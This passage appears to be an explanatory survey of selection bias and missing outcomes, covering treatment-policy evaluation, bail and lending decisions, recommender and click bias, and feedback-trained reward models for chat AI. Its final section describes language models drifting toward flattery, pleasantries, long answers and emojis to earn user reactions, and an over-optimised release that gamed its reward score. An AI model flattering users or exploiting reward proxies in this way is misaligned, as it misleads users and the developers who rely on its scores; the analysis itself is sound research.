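The reference value changes from row to row because the policy under evaluation lowers the doses after a missing reward. The bridge was the most accurate method throughout, but with 80% of rewards missing its estimate was still more than double the reference value. Imputation did worst. It predicted the missing rewards from the recorded ones, which were too favourable.

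This was also a fairly easy test, because the states include the SOFA score, and subtracting one recorded score from the next should give the missing reward directly. The remaining errors therefore probably come from the difficulty of estimating the bridge rather than from a lack of information. The answers to a quality-of-life questionnaire could not be calculated from the states in this way. A patient might also skip the questionnaire because of a fall that shows up in the next state but would hardly have changed the answers. This would violate the first assumption, and the violation might not be detectable from the recorded data.

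### A treatment gain that disappeared

Recovering missing outcomes does not remove confounding, which can make a learned policy look good even when nearly every outcome is recorded. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies on data from 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry to choose among six treatment options, mostly drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin. The outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. About 90% of patients had a recorded outcome, and the study excluded the rest.

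A policy learned with conservative Q-learning scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors under fitted Q evaluation (p = 0.048). The gain was 0.0101 when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the larger gain is only 6% of a point.

Severity at admission affects both the treatment patients receive and how well they recover. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and based the reward on the difference between actual and predicted disability. After a similar adjustment to the deterioration penalty, the gain was 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, the adjustment reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

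In theory, subtracting the prediction should not affect the gain, because a prediction made before treatment is the same whichever treatment follows, so subtracting it changes the value of every policy equally. The fall in the gain therefore suggests that the original evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity. Part of the fall at three months could be because the adjusted reward also drops a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. But the one-year reward never had these terms, and the gain disappeared there too.

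A standard sensitivity check, the E-value, had not detected the problem because it applies to unrecorded factors, and severity was recorded. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's approximate calculation gave a high value, 18, for the gain of 0.0101. Propensity weighting did not help either, because its effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the reward and the method of evaluation.

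### Outcomes that an earlier decision prevents

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after approving the loan, and a doctor sees the result of a blood test only after ordering it. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on these labels estimates risk among the people a decision-maker accepted, which may differ from the risk among everyone considered.

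In a hypothetical example, 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half have relatives in court who will take them in, and 10% of these defendants would reoffend on bail. Of the other half, 50% would, so the true reoffending rate for all 1,000 is 30%. Judge Stone, who can see the relatives, releases 60% of the defendants with family support and 20% of the rest. Of the 400 people released, 80 (20%) reoffend. The files do not mention the relatives, so propensity weighting can use only the overall 40% chance of release. It counts each released defendant 2.5 times, so its estimate is still 20%.

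Some defendants have no chance of release. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to fill in the missing outcomes in such cases. They first predict the human decision, which is recorded for everyone. Where the predicted chance of acceptance is below some small threshold, they treat the experts' judgement as if it were the outcome.

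The researchers tried filling in outcomes this way, with a threshold of 5%, on calls about 47,305 children to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, and it was available only if a call worker had passed the case on for investigation. Filling in outcomes made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few calls were near-certain rejections. It helped a great deal in a second version of the data, but the researchers had constructed that version so that the experts' confident rejections were correct.

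The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but the cases where this matters have no outcomes to check it against. Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to prediction. If a law denies bail to murder suspects, judges will agree on those cases whether or not the suspects would reoffend.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a defendant whom one judge jailed might have gone free under another. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) both use this fact to compare judges with algorithms.

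Suppose Judges Hall and Stone each see 1,000 defendants, and the two groups are similar. Hall releases 700 and Stone releases 400. An algorithm ranks Hall's 700 by predicted risk and jails the riskiest 300. The outcomes of the remaining 400 are all on record, so one can compare their reoffending rate with that of Stone's 400. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that algorithms outperformed some judges in such comparisons, though it calls the method heuristic. The method tests only what happens when an algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge did, so it provides no evidence about the 300 whom Hall kept in jail.

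Chen and colleagues treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning one that shifts a decision but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. This works only if judges differ in how readily they release people and their caseloads are comparable in both recorded and unrecorded respects. The judge must also not affect reoffending except through the release decision, for example by setting stricter bail conditions. Each of the three judges below sees 500 defendants with family support and 500 without.

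| | Stone | Hall | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, with family support | 300 | 450 | 500 |
| Released, without family support | 100 | 250 | 200 |
| Total released | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| Reoffended | 80 | 170 | 150 |

Hall releases 300 more people than Stone and sees 90 more reoffend. Dividing 90 by 300 gives 30%, the true rate for all defendants. In general, the formula is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

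where X is the file, D is 1 for a release, Y is 1 if the person would reoffend, and Z is a number that identifies the judge.

The calculation works for Hall because half of the 300 extra people have family support, as do half of all defendants. Of the extra people Reed releases, 200 have support and 100 do not, so comparing Reed with Stone gives 70/300, or 23%, which is too low.

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right exactly when, among defendants with the same file, the judge's effect on the chance of release is uncorrelated with the defendant's risk. This is true if the file contains everything that predicts reoffending, or if all judges respond to the unrecorded facts in the same additive way. They consider such conditions too strong for many applications. A court with all three judges could detect a problem from its records, because Hall and Reed release equally many people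 but see different numbers reoffend. A court with only Stone and Reed could not detect it this way.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Without that condition, an analyst can still calculate a range. Hall's 170 reoffenders are 17% of all 1,000 defendants. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 in jail might have reoffended, so the true rate is between 17% and 47%. The same reasoning gives 8% to 68% for Stone and 15% to 45% for Reed. If the caseloads are comparable, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 17% to 45%. Chen and colleagues prove that narrowing this range requires further assumptions.

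If one judge's lowest possible rate were above another's highest, their caseloads could not be comparable. Overlapping ranges do not prove that the caseloads are comparable, because a court could still be sending its harder cases to one judge.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If every kind of defendant with this file has a risk between 10% and 50%, whatever the unrecorded facts, the three judges' records together put the overall rate between 20% and 30%. The analyst can also limit how much a judge's private knowledge can matter. If the people Stone jailed would reoffend between 1 and 2.5 times as often as the people Stone released, Stone's records alone put the overall rate between 20% and 38%. The analyst has to choose the 2.5 by judgement, because checking it would require the missing outcomes of the people Stone jailed.

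A wide range may be enough to settle a decision. If the court denies bail only when the risk exceeds 50%, it grants bail to a defendant whose risk is between 17% and 45%. When a range includes the cut-off, Chen and colleagues choose the side on which the range extends further, which minimises the worst possible error. They tested this method on 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the applications these officers rejected.

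The range-based method predicted repayment more accurately than a model trained on approved loans alone, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on information outside the data. Weighting by recorded features helped little. The range-based method also did better than the exact formula, even where the formula's condition held, perhaps because a ratio of two estimated covariances is noisy. Since the researchers assigned the officers at random, the test does not show how well the method works when real assignments are not random.

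Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to disputes about whether an algorithm is needlessly unfair. In some cases they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Here accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and fairness means that the two groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates. A single estimate of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness requires much stronger assumptions. Outcomes must be missing at random, and every kind of case must have a chance of being observed.

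### Models that choose which outcomes they see

When a model takes over a lender's decisions, it also determines which outcomes are recorded for its later training. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this problem together with the fact that using a model can change the people it makes predictions about. In medicine, for example, a prediction of high risk may lead to early treatment that prevents the disease. If the prediction also determines who gets a diagnostic test, the next version of the model will learn only from patients the current version selected for testing.

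Their main example shows that retraining on accepted cases can go wrong even if nobody's behaviour changes. There are two types of loan applicant, x = −1 (90% of applicants) and x = 1 (10%), and everyone would repay. The model estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), with θ between 0 and some maximum. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

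Retraining on everyone's outcomes sets θ to 0, and the lender accepts all applicants. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the accepted type a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected type 0.7%. Later rounds never correct this, because the lender sees no outcomes for the rejected type. The example is a little contrived, since this model cannot represent the fact that everyone repays.

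Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the real outcomes of accepted applicants and a worst-case loss for rejected ones, based on a range [l, u] for each applicant's chance of repaying. For a standard type of linear model, they prove that one round of this retraining ends up close to where retraining with all the outcomes would have ended:

distance ≤ (R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l)

O is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, R limits the size of the features, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and each range is 50 percentage points wide, the average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Accepting more people or narrowing the ranges reduces this average. In a lending experiment, the method performed almost as well as retraining with complete outcomes.

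The guarantee requires each range to contain the true probability. Valdrighi and colleagues show how outcomes from earlier rounds can narrow the ranges, but this depends on an assumption about how much the chance of repayment shifts when the model changes. If the lender has never accepted a certain type of applicant, it has no outcomes to check that type's range against. It could obtain some by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

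## What do recommender logs reveal about what people value?

A film site has the same problem as the lender, because it finds out whether people like a film only after showing it to them. It also loses information at several later steps. Suppose a site with 10,000 subscribers adds a documentary about bridges, and its recommender puts the film on 1,000 home pages. Of those 1,000 subscribers, 400 notice the film, 60 watch it and 6 rate it, giving it an average of 4.5 stars.

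The other 9,994 subscribers leave a blank in the site's table of ratings. Some never had the film on their home page, some overlooked it, some noticed it and weren't interested, and some watched it without rating it. The log looks the same whether a subscriber overlooked the film or decided against it.

### From the home page to the rating

Exposure bias comes from the first step. The recommender picked the 1,000 subscribers because it predicted that they would like the film, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of the other 9,000. Wang et al. (2020) point out that ratings depend on both how people come across films and which films they like. Their method models exposure using records of who saw which films, then corrects the ratings for it.

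Exposure bias is especially harmful when a system acts on its highest prediction. Strehl and colleagues imagine a log with a million displays of one advertisement and a hundred of another. A model that cannot fit both well will fit the first at the expense of the second. The system may then choose the second advertisement because of a prediction based on very little data.

Position bias arises at the next step, because people are more likely to notice items near the top of a page. The last step adds self-selection, because people choose which films to rate.

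### Songs people chose and songs picked at random

Measuring self-selection requires ratings that people did not choose to give. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports ratings of this kind, collected in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Each of 35,786 listeners was given 30-second clips of ten songs, picked at random from a set of 1,000, and rated them. The researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the listeners had already given while using the service.

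High ratings were far rarer among the random songs. The two ratings generally agreed in the roughly 1,700 cases where a listener had rated the same song both ways, so the difference is not due to people answering surveys more harshly. The researchers used 400 listeners' ratings of random songs to estimate how often each kind of opinion reaches the ordinary log. The last column is one divided by that rate.

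| Listener's opinion | Chance that the log contains it | Opinions each recorded rating stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% | 71 |
| 2 stars | 1.1% | 91 |
| 3 stars | 2.7% | 37 |
| 4 stars | 6.3% | 16 |
| 5 stars | 22.5% | 4 |

If listeners' true ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5 stars, they would average 3, but the ratings in the log would average 4.4.

These rates depend on both whether listeners hear a song and whether they choose to rate it. In the survey, 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. For songs they love, 94% said they rate "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Listeners therefore report rating hated songs nearly as readily as loved ones, yet a five-star opinion is 16 times as likely as a one-star opinion to reach the log. Exposure probably explains much of the difference.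 Listeners' ratings influence what their station plays, so songs they hate seldom come on.

Marlin and colleagues then trained two models on the ratings that listeners had chosen to give, and tested them on the random songs. Both models sorted listeners into groups with similar tastes, but only one allowed for the recording rates in the table. Its predictions were off by 0.71 stars on average, compared with 1.21 for the other. When the researchers instead fitted the rates to the self-selected log, the model lost much of this advantage, because the best-fitting version predicted two stars for almost every missing song. The improvement therefore depended on having some random ratings.

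Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, used a version of the data that Yahoo released to researchers, now known as Yahoo R3. It has 54,000 ratings of random songs and about 250,000 ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate. They tested each model on both kinds. The basic model, which ignores selection, predicted ratings of the chosen songs most accurately but did worse on the random songs than the models that correct for selection. A company that tests models only on its own log could therefore pick the wrong one.

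Marlin and Zemel argue that random songs are the better test because a recommender has to judge songs that the listener has not yet rated. The corrected models were also better at putting the ten random songs in order of preference. This is closer to what a station needs than precise predictions for every song, since no station plays songs at random and precision arguably matters little for songs a listener would hate.

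*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) trained and tested several methods separately on Yahoo's self-selected ratings and its random ratings. Average errors were lower on the random ratings, even though there are far fewer of them. This does not show how well a model trained on self-selected ratings predicts random ones, because each test used the same kind of rating as the training.

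### Weighting a table of ratings

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply propensity weighting to a table with U users and I items. They compare recommending a film with giving a patient a drug, since in both cases we see the outcome only for the people who received it. To estimate how far a set of predicted ratings is from the truth, they calculate

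estimated error = (1 / (U × I)) × Σ δ(u, i) / P(u, i)

The sum runs over the recorded ratings, where δ(u, i) is the error in the prediction for user u and item i, and P(u, i) is the probability that the log contains that rating. The usual method instead takes a plain average of the errors over the recorded ratings.

To test this, they needed a complete set of ratings, so they took 100,000 real film ratings, used a model to fill in the missing ones, and adjusted the results to match a realistic distribution of stars. They then hid about 95% of the entries, keeping four- and five-star ratings 64 times as often as one-star ratings. The table compares two sets of predictions that are perfect except for one type of mistake, and both sets contain the same number of mistakes.

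| Mistake in the predictions | True average error | Plain average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first mistake is much worse for viewers, who would get films they hate. But the plain average favors the predictions with that mistake, because hardly any one-star ratings were recorded that would show it.

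Schnabel and colleagues also used the weights to train a matrix factorisation model. The model describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together and adding offsets. They trained it on self-selected ratings, with and without the weights, and tested it on ratings of randomly chosen items. They used Yahoo R3 and a new dataset in which 290 online workers looked for a coat in a simulated shop with 300 coats. Each worker rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random.

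| Mean squared error on random items | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% for the songs but only 9% for the coats. The weights for the songs came from comparing the log with about 2,700 of the random ratings (5%), so they could depend on the rating itself. For the coats, the researchers estimated the probabilities from recorded features such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour. These weights cannot correct for people avoiding coats they dislike for unrecorded reasons. The datasets also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

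Some of the gain on songs probably comes from lowering the predictions overall. That reduces squared error, but it doesn't necessarily change which song a listener hears first.

In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting did no worse than the unweighted method even when they estimated the probabilities from very few random ratings. This is encouraging, but selection in the simulations depended only on the rating, as their estimation method assumed.

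### Clicks and position

Ratings are scarce, so many systems learn from clicks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, split the chance of a click on a search result into two parts:

P(click) = P(user examines the result | position) × P(click | user examines it)

For example, suppose 30% of searchers want paper A and 60% want paper B. Everyone looks at the first result, which is A, but only 20% look as far as the fifth, which is B. A gets clicks from 30% of searchers and B from 12%. Dividing each click rate by the share of searchers who look at that position gives 30% and 60%, which puts the papers in the right order.

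Joachims and colleagues use a small experiment to estimate how likely people are to examine each position. In a sample of searches, the engine swaps the top result with the one at another position. If paper A's share of clicks falls from 30% to 6% when it moves from first place to fifth, only its position can explain the fall, so people examine fifth place a fifth as often as first. The engine can then use these estimates to weight ordinary clicks.

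Some clicks are mistakes, but they don't necessarily change which ranking system scores best. If people who examine an irrelevant result click on it at the same rate in every position, the mistakes add the same amount to every ranking's score on average. This no longer holds if people click on top results more readily because they trust the search engine, though the click model could be extended to cover this.

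In simulations, extra clicks barely helped a system that ignored position. With more clicks, a system that weighted clicks to correct for position approached the performance of one that had learned from complete human judgements. With few clicks, the unweighted system did better because its estimates were less noisy. Overestimating a small chance that a user had looked at a result did little harm, but underestimating it could make the weighted system perform worse.

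They also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks and a week of swaps. The test mixed two systems' results in one list and counted which system's results got more clicks. The weighted system beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, and it beat an unweighted system on 95 and lost on 60. This is good evidence that the correction finds results people click on, though it comes from one specialised engine.

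Deliberate swaps make some results worse, so later work tried to avoid them. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) uses logs from several ranking systems, which can place the same result at different positions. Another approach estimates relevance and position bias together, but *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) warns that a poor relevance model skews the estimates of position bias, and that a good one is as hard to build as the ranking system itself.

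### Do the corrections work in practice?

Aslanyan and Porwal (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, found that two models with position corrections clearly outperformed an uncorrected one on eBay data, but they tested the models offline, without showing the new rankings to shoppers. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) notes that offline results can differ from live ones because the feedback is biased. It also says that most corrections need particular data, architectures or training methods, which makes them harder to use in industry.

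Randomised test sets avoid self-selection but have other problems. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examines bias in how debiasing methods are evaluated. Yahoo R3 also calls for caution because, by simple calculation, ten random songs out of 1,000 will include none of a listener's ten favourites about 90% of the time. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model can tell decent songs from poor ones, but a radio station also needs to find the few that a listener would love.

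### How a recommender narrows its own data

A recommender's current choices determine which reactions it can log later, so more data can correct its overestimates of an item's appeal but not underestimates that make it stop recommending the item. For example, a music station might try each new song on ten listeners and drop any song that gets two likes or fewer. A song that half of all listeners would like has a 5.5% chance of failing this test, and the station would never discover its mistake because it would stop playing the song. A song that only 20% would like has a 32% chance of passing, but that mistake is less serious because the station would keep playing the song and soon have enough reactions to see that it is unpopular.

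Position can have the same effect. If the search engine ranks papers by raw clicks, paper A stays on top with 30% against B's 12%, and each day adds more evidence in its favour. Weighting the clicks can break this cycle as long as some people still look at fifth place. Once the station stops playing a song, only new trials can help, as with the lender's rejected applicants.

The feedback loop can also change people's choices and what others produce for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that people tend to follow accounts that a ranking algorithm has shown them, and that writers may learn to post what the algorithm ranks highly. So even a chronological list of posts from the accounts someone follows partly reflects earlier rankings.

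### Clicks that people would not endorse

Even if a site solved all these problems and knew what each person would click on if they noticed every item, those clicks would be an imperfect guide to what people value, because people sometimes click on things they wish they hadn't. Weighting corrects for missing clicks, but it can't show whether someone valued what they clicked on.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare inferring what users want from what they consume to watching a party guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

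In their mathematical model, a user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. While the thoughtful side is interested, an item is worth v on average, and after each item the interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, the user gets nothing more from the site, but after each item there is a probability p that impulse leads straight to the next one. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items is

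T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to the thoughtful side is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The following figures use v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

A session of 19 items can be worth 19 to the user or only 1, and its length does not show which. If p rises above 0.909, the expected value becomes negative and the user stops visiting. The site's operator sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero.

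In this case, a site that maximised session length would give the user no benefit, even if its designers sincerely wanted to make people happy and used session length to measure happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in designed to serve the user would have the same problem if it relied only on the user's behaviour.

More compelling content can be good for users in this model. Suppose that making items harder to resist also makes them more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p. With q still at 0.9, the user is best off when p is about 0.68, with sessions of around 12 items. Engagement is a good guide up to that point. Beyond it, sessions can grow to about 30 items while their value falls to zero.

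The model equates a person's real preferences with those of their thoughtful side, which is both a simplification and a philosophical assumption. It also shows only that what people engage with can differ from what they value, not how often this happens.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering for two minutes. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each of the ones collected. Because they rated every tweet rather than choosing which to rate, self-selection in the ratings cannot explain the results.

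Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political ones. The algorithm's tweets also contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and it was misleading for political tweets.

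The participants were volunteers from an online work platform who agreed to install a browser extension. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row may also have tired them.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may endorse a one-sided feed on reflection, so ranking by what they say they want can reinforce their existing views. Milli and colleagues contrast this with work on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial and religious groups. They also caution that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and that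 a larger pool might have contained more civil posts from the other side.

### The case for behavioural data

Clicks still have advantages. Joachims and colleagues describe them as cheap, timely and based on each user's own needs. An expert who judges search results has to guess what the searcher meant by a short query. Expert judgments also have a selection effect, because experts judge only the most promising documents and the rest are usually treated as irrelevant.

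How much a click reveals depends on the setting. Someone who clicks on a scientific article in a list of search results is probably looking for something they would still want on reflection. Two minutes spent on an infuriating tweet is weaker evidence of what someone values, because impulse plays a larger part. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement is a good measure of what people value where p is low, and a site needs information besides session length to know where p is low.

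### Surveys and the people who do not answer them

A site can get such information by asking people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses survey answers to help rank short videos on Facebook. The survey appears at random in people's feeds with the question "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). People answer on a five-point scale.

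Endigest, which publishes AI-written summaries of engineering posts, reports that signals such as watch time and likes identified people's true interests with a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos these signals picked out for someone were a poor match.

Meta reports that the new model, which uses survey answers about what people want, increased engagement and retention as well as satisfaction. According to Endigest, Meta corrects the answers for sampling and non-response. The reported gains are for the whole model, so they do not show how much that correction contributed. Meta still lists bias in sampling and survey delivery as something to reduce.

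Survey non-response is also a selection effect, and it can distort even a randomised experiment, because random assignment doesn't ensure that the people who answer are alike in both groups. Suppose a site assigns 1,000 people at random to each of two designs, and 600 in each group are satisfied. With the old design, 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer the survey, so 60 of the 100 answers are positive. The new design puts the survey behind a menu that dissatisfied users rarely open, so only 5% of them answer, while 10% of satisfied users still do. The site then gets 60 positive answers and 20 negative ones, and satisfaction appears to have risen from 60% to 75%.

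*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) treats this as a missing-data problem and proposes adjusting for differences between the people who respond in each group. It argues that, for one of the quantities it studies, a simple regression on recorded characteristics may do about as well as more complicated methods.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, used propensity weighting to correct a model of satisfaction for differences in response rates. The correction improved predictions where few people respond without worsening them where many do. In live experiments, ranking recommendations by these predictions increased user satisfaction. This is more direct evidence for a correction than Meta's results, because the correction specifically addressed response rates.

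As with the coats, if annoyed people answer a survey less often than contented people with the same recorded features, weighting by those features cannot correct for the difference. Surveys run within a site also miss everyone who has already left. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, those who leave include people who had found it too hard to stop using the site, and their answers would be among the most informative.

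## What does a language model learn from the users who choose to give feedback?

Chat services have the same gap in their records as film sites, because most people read an answer without leaving feedback. The few reactions that users do leave can help train the next version of the model.

Suppose 1,000 people get a blunt answer and 700 are satisfied, while another 1,000 get a flattering answer and 600 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up for the blunt answer and 5% for the flattering one, the log contains 14 thumbs-ups for the blunt answer and 30 for the flattering one. As in log B, every recorded success is real, but a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to flatter, even though the blunt answer satisfied more people.

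### How a reaction becomes a reward

Developers traditionally train a reward model on comparisons in which paid annotators pick the better of two answers. Users seldom see two answers, so a reward model trained on their feedback usually predicts how likely a user is to react in a particular way to a single answer.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. For most of these they trained a classifier u on the conversation so far, x, and the response, y, by minimising

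−[ s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

Here s is 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function. Silence counts as 0 whatever the reason, so the classifier's score mixes how much people like a response with how readily they react to that kind of response.

OpenAI does not train on business users' data unless they opt in, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Its training data therefore presumably under-represents office work, regardless of which users choose to give feedback.

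### What Meta's classifiers picked up

Meta wanted to increase engagement, and seven of the eight models it released after the public launch did so in week-long randomised tests. The classifiers for thumbs-ups and continued chats looked promising at first. Their scores agreed closely with those of Meta's main reward model, which learned from annotators' comparisons. But Nie and colleagues found four patterns that made them unsafe to optimise directly:

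- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The classifier therefore favours long answers over questions, even where the question made the answer possible.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the classifier rewards pleasantries.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can predict reactions by recognising the type of request, without judging the response.
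- The classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

As an example of the third pattern, suppose 8% of role-play responses and 2% of images get a thumbs-up, regardless of quality. A classifier that always predicts 8% for role-play and 2% for images is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones. Nie and colleagues don't quantify any of the four effects.

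Meta kept two of the classifiers, for continued chats and thumbs-ups, to help rank samples. A model generates several responses to the same prompt, and the highest-scoring one is added to the training data if its score is above a threshold. Meta did this because of the four patterns and the failure of version 12, which it had trained too aggressively with reinforcement learning. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the reward model for internal traffic scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

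Version 12 is only indirect evidence about thumbs ratings, because most of its reward came from annotators' comparisons, but it does show what can happen when training heavily optimizes an imperfect score. Ranking optimizes the score less heavily. Choosing the best of k responses makes any one response at most k times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning can continue until the model gives responses it would almost never have given before. Ranking also compares responses to the same prompt, so a type of request that attracts many thumbs-ups raises all of their scores alike. Ranking does not correct the preference for long answers and farewells.

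Comparing scores across prompts caused problems even with the main reward model. When Nie and colleagues chose the prompts with the lowest average scores as the difficult ones, they got four times too many romantic and role-play prompts, because long conversations score lower. They switched to choosing prompts whose candidate responses varied most in score.

Correcting the reward model is not always enough to correct the language model's behavior. In one experiment, all emojis were hidden from the reward model, yet the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the language model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

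### Four reasons behind a copy or its absence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate liking an answer from reacting to it. Their method, ImplicitRM, learns from actions such as copying or sharing an answer. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user both likes it and is inclined to act:

copy = liked × inclined to act

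Each factor is 0 or 1, so there are four groups. The table shows their sizes for a kind of answer that users like 60% of the time and are inclined to act on 25% of the time.

| Group | Share of all answers | Copied? | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, inclined to act | 15% | Yes | – |
| Disliked, inclined to act | 10% | No | 12% |
| Liked, not inclined to act | 45% | No | 53% |
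| Disliked, not inclined to act | 30% | No | 35% |

The log shows only whether each answer belongs to the first group. ImplicitRM estimates the rest as follows:

1. Two small networks read the same numerical summary of the prompt and answer. One estimates L, the probability that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates A, the probability that the user was inclined to act.
2. Bayes' rule turns L and A into group probabilities for each uncopied answer. The probability that the user liked it anyway is L(1 − A) / (1 − LA), or 0.45 / 0.85 = 53% in the example.
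3. These probabilities serve as fractional labels. An uncopied answer counts as 53% liked and 47% disliked when the first network is updated, and as 12% inclined and 88% not inclined when the second is. A copied answer counts as fully liked and fully inclined.
4. The updated networks give new group probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

The aim is to maximise the likelihood of the observed copies, which is the product of the probabilities LA for each copied answer and 1 − LA for each uncopied one. Statisticians have long used this kind of alternation, called expectation–maximisation, for data with hidden categories.

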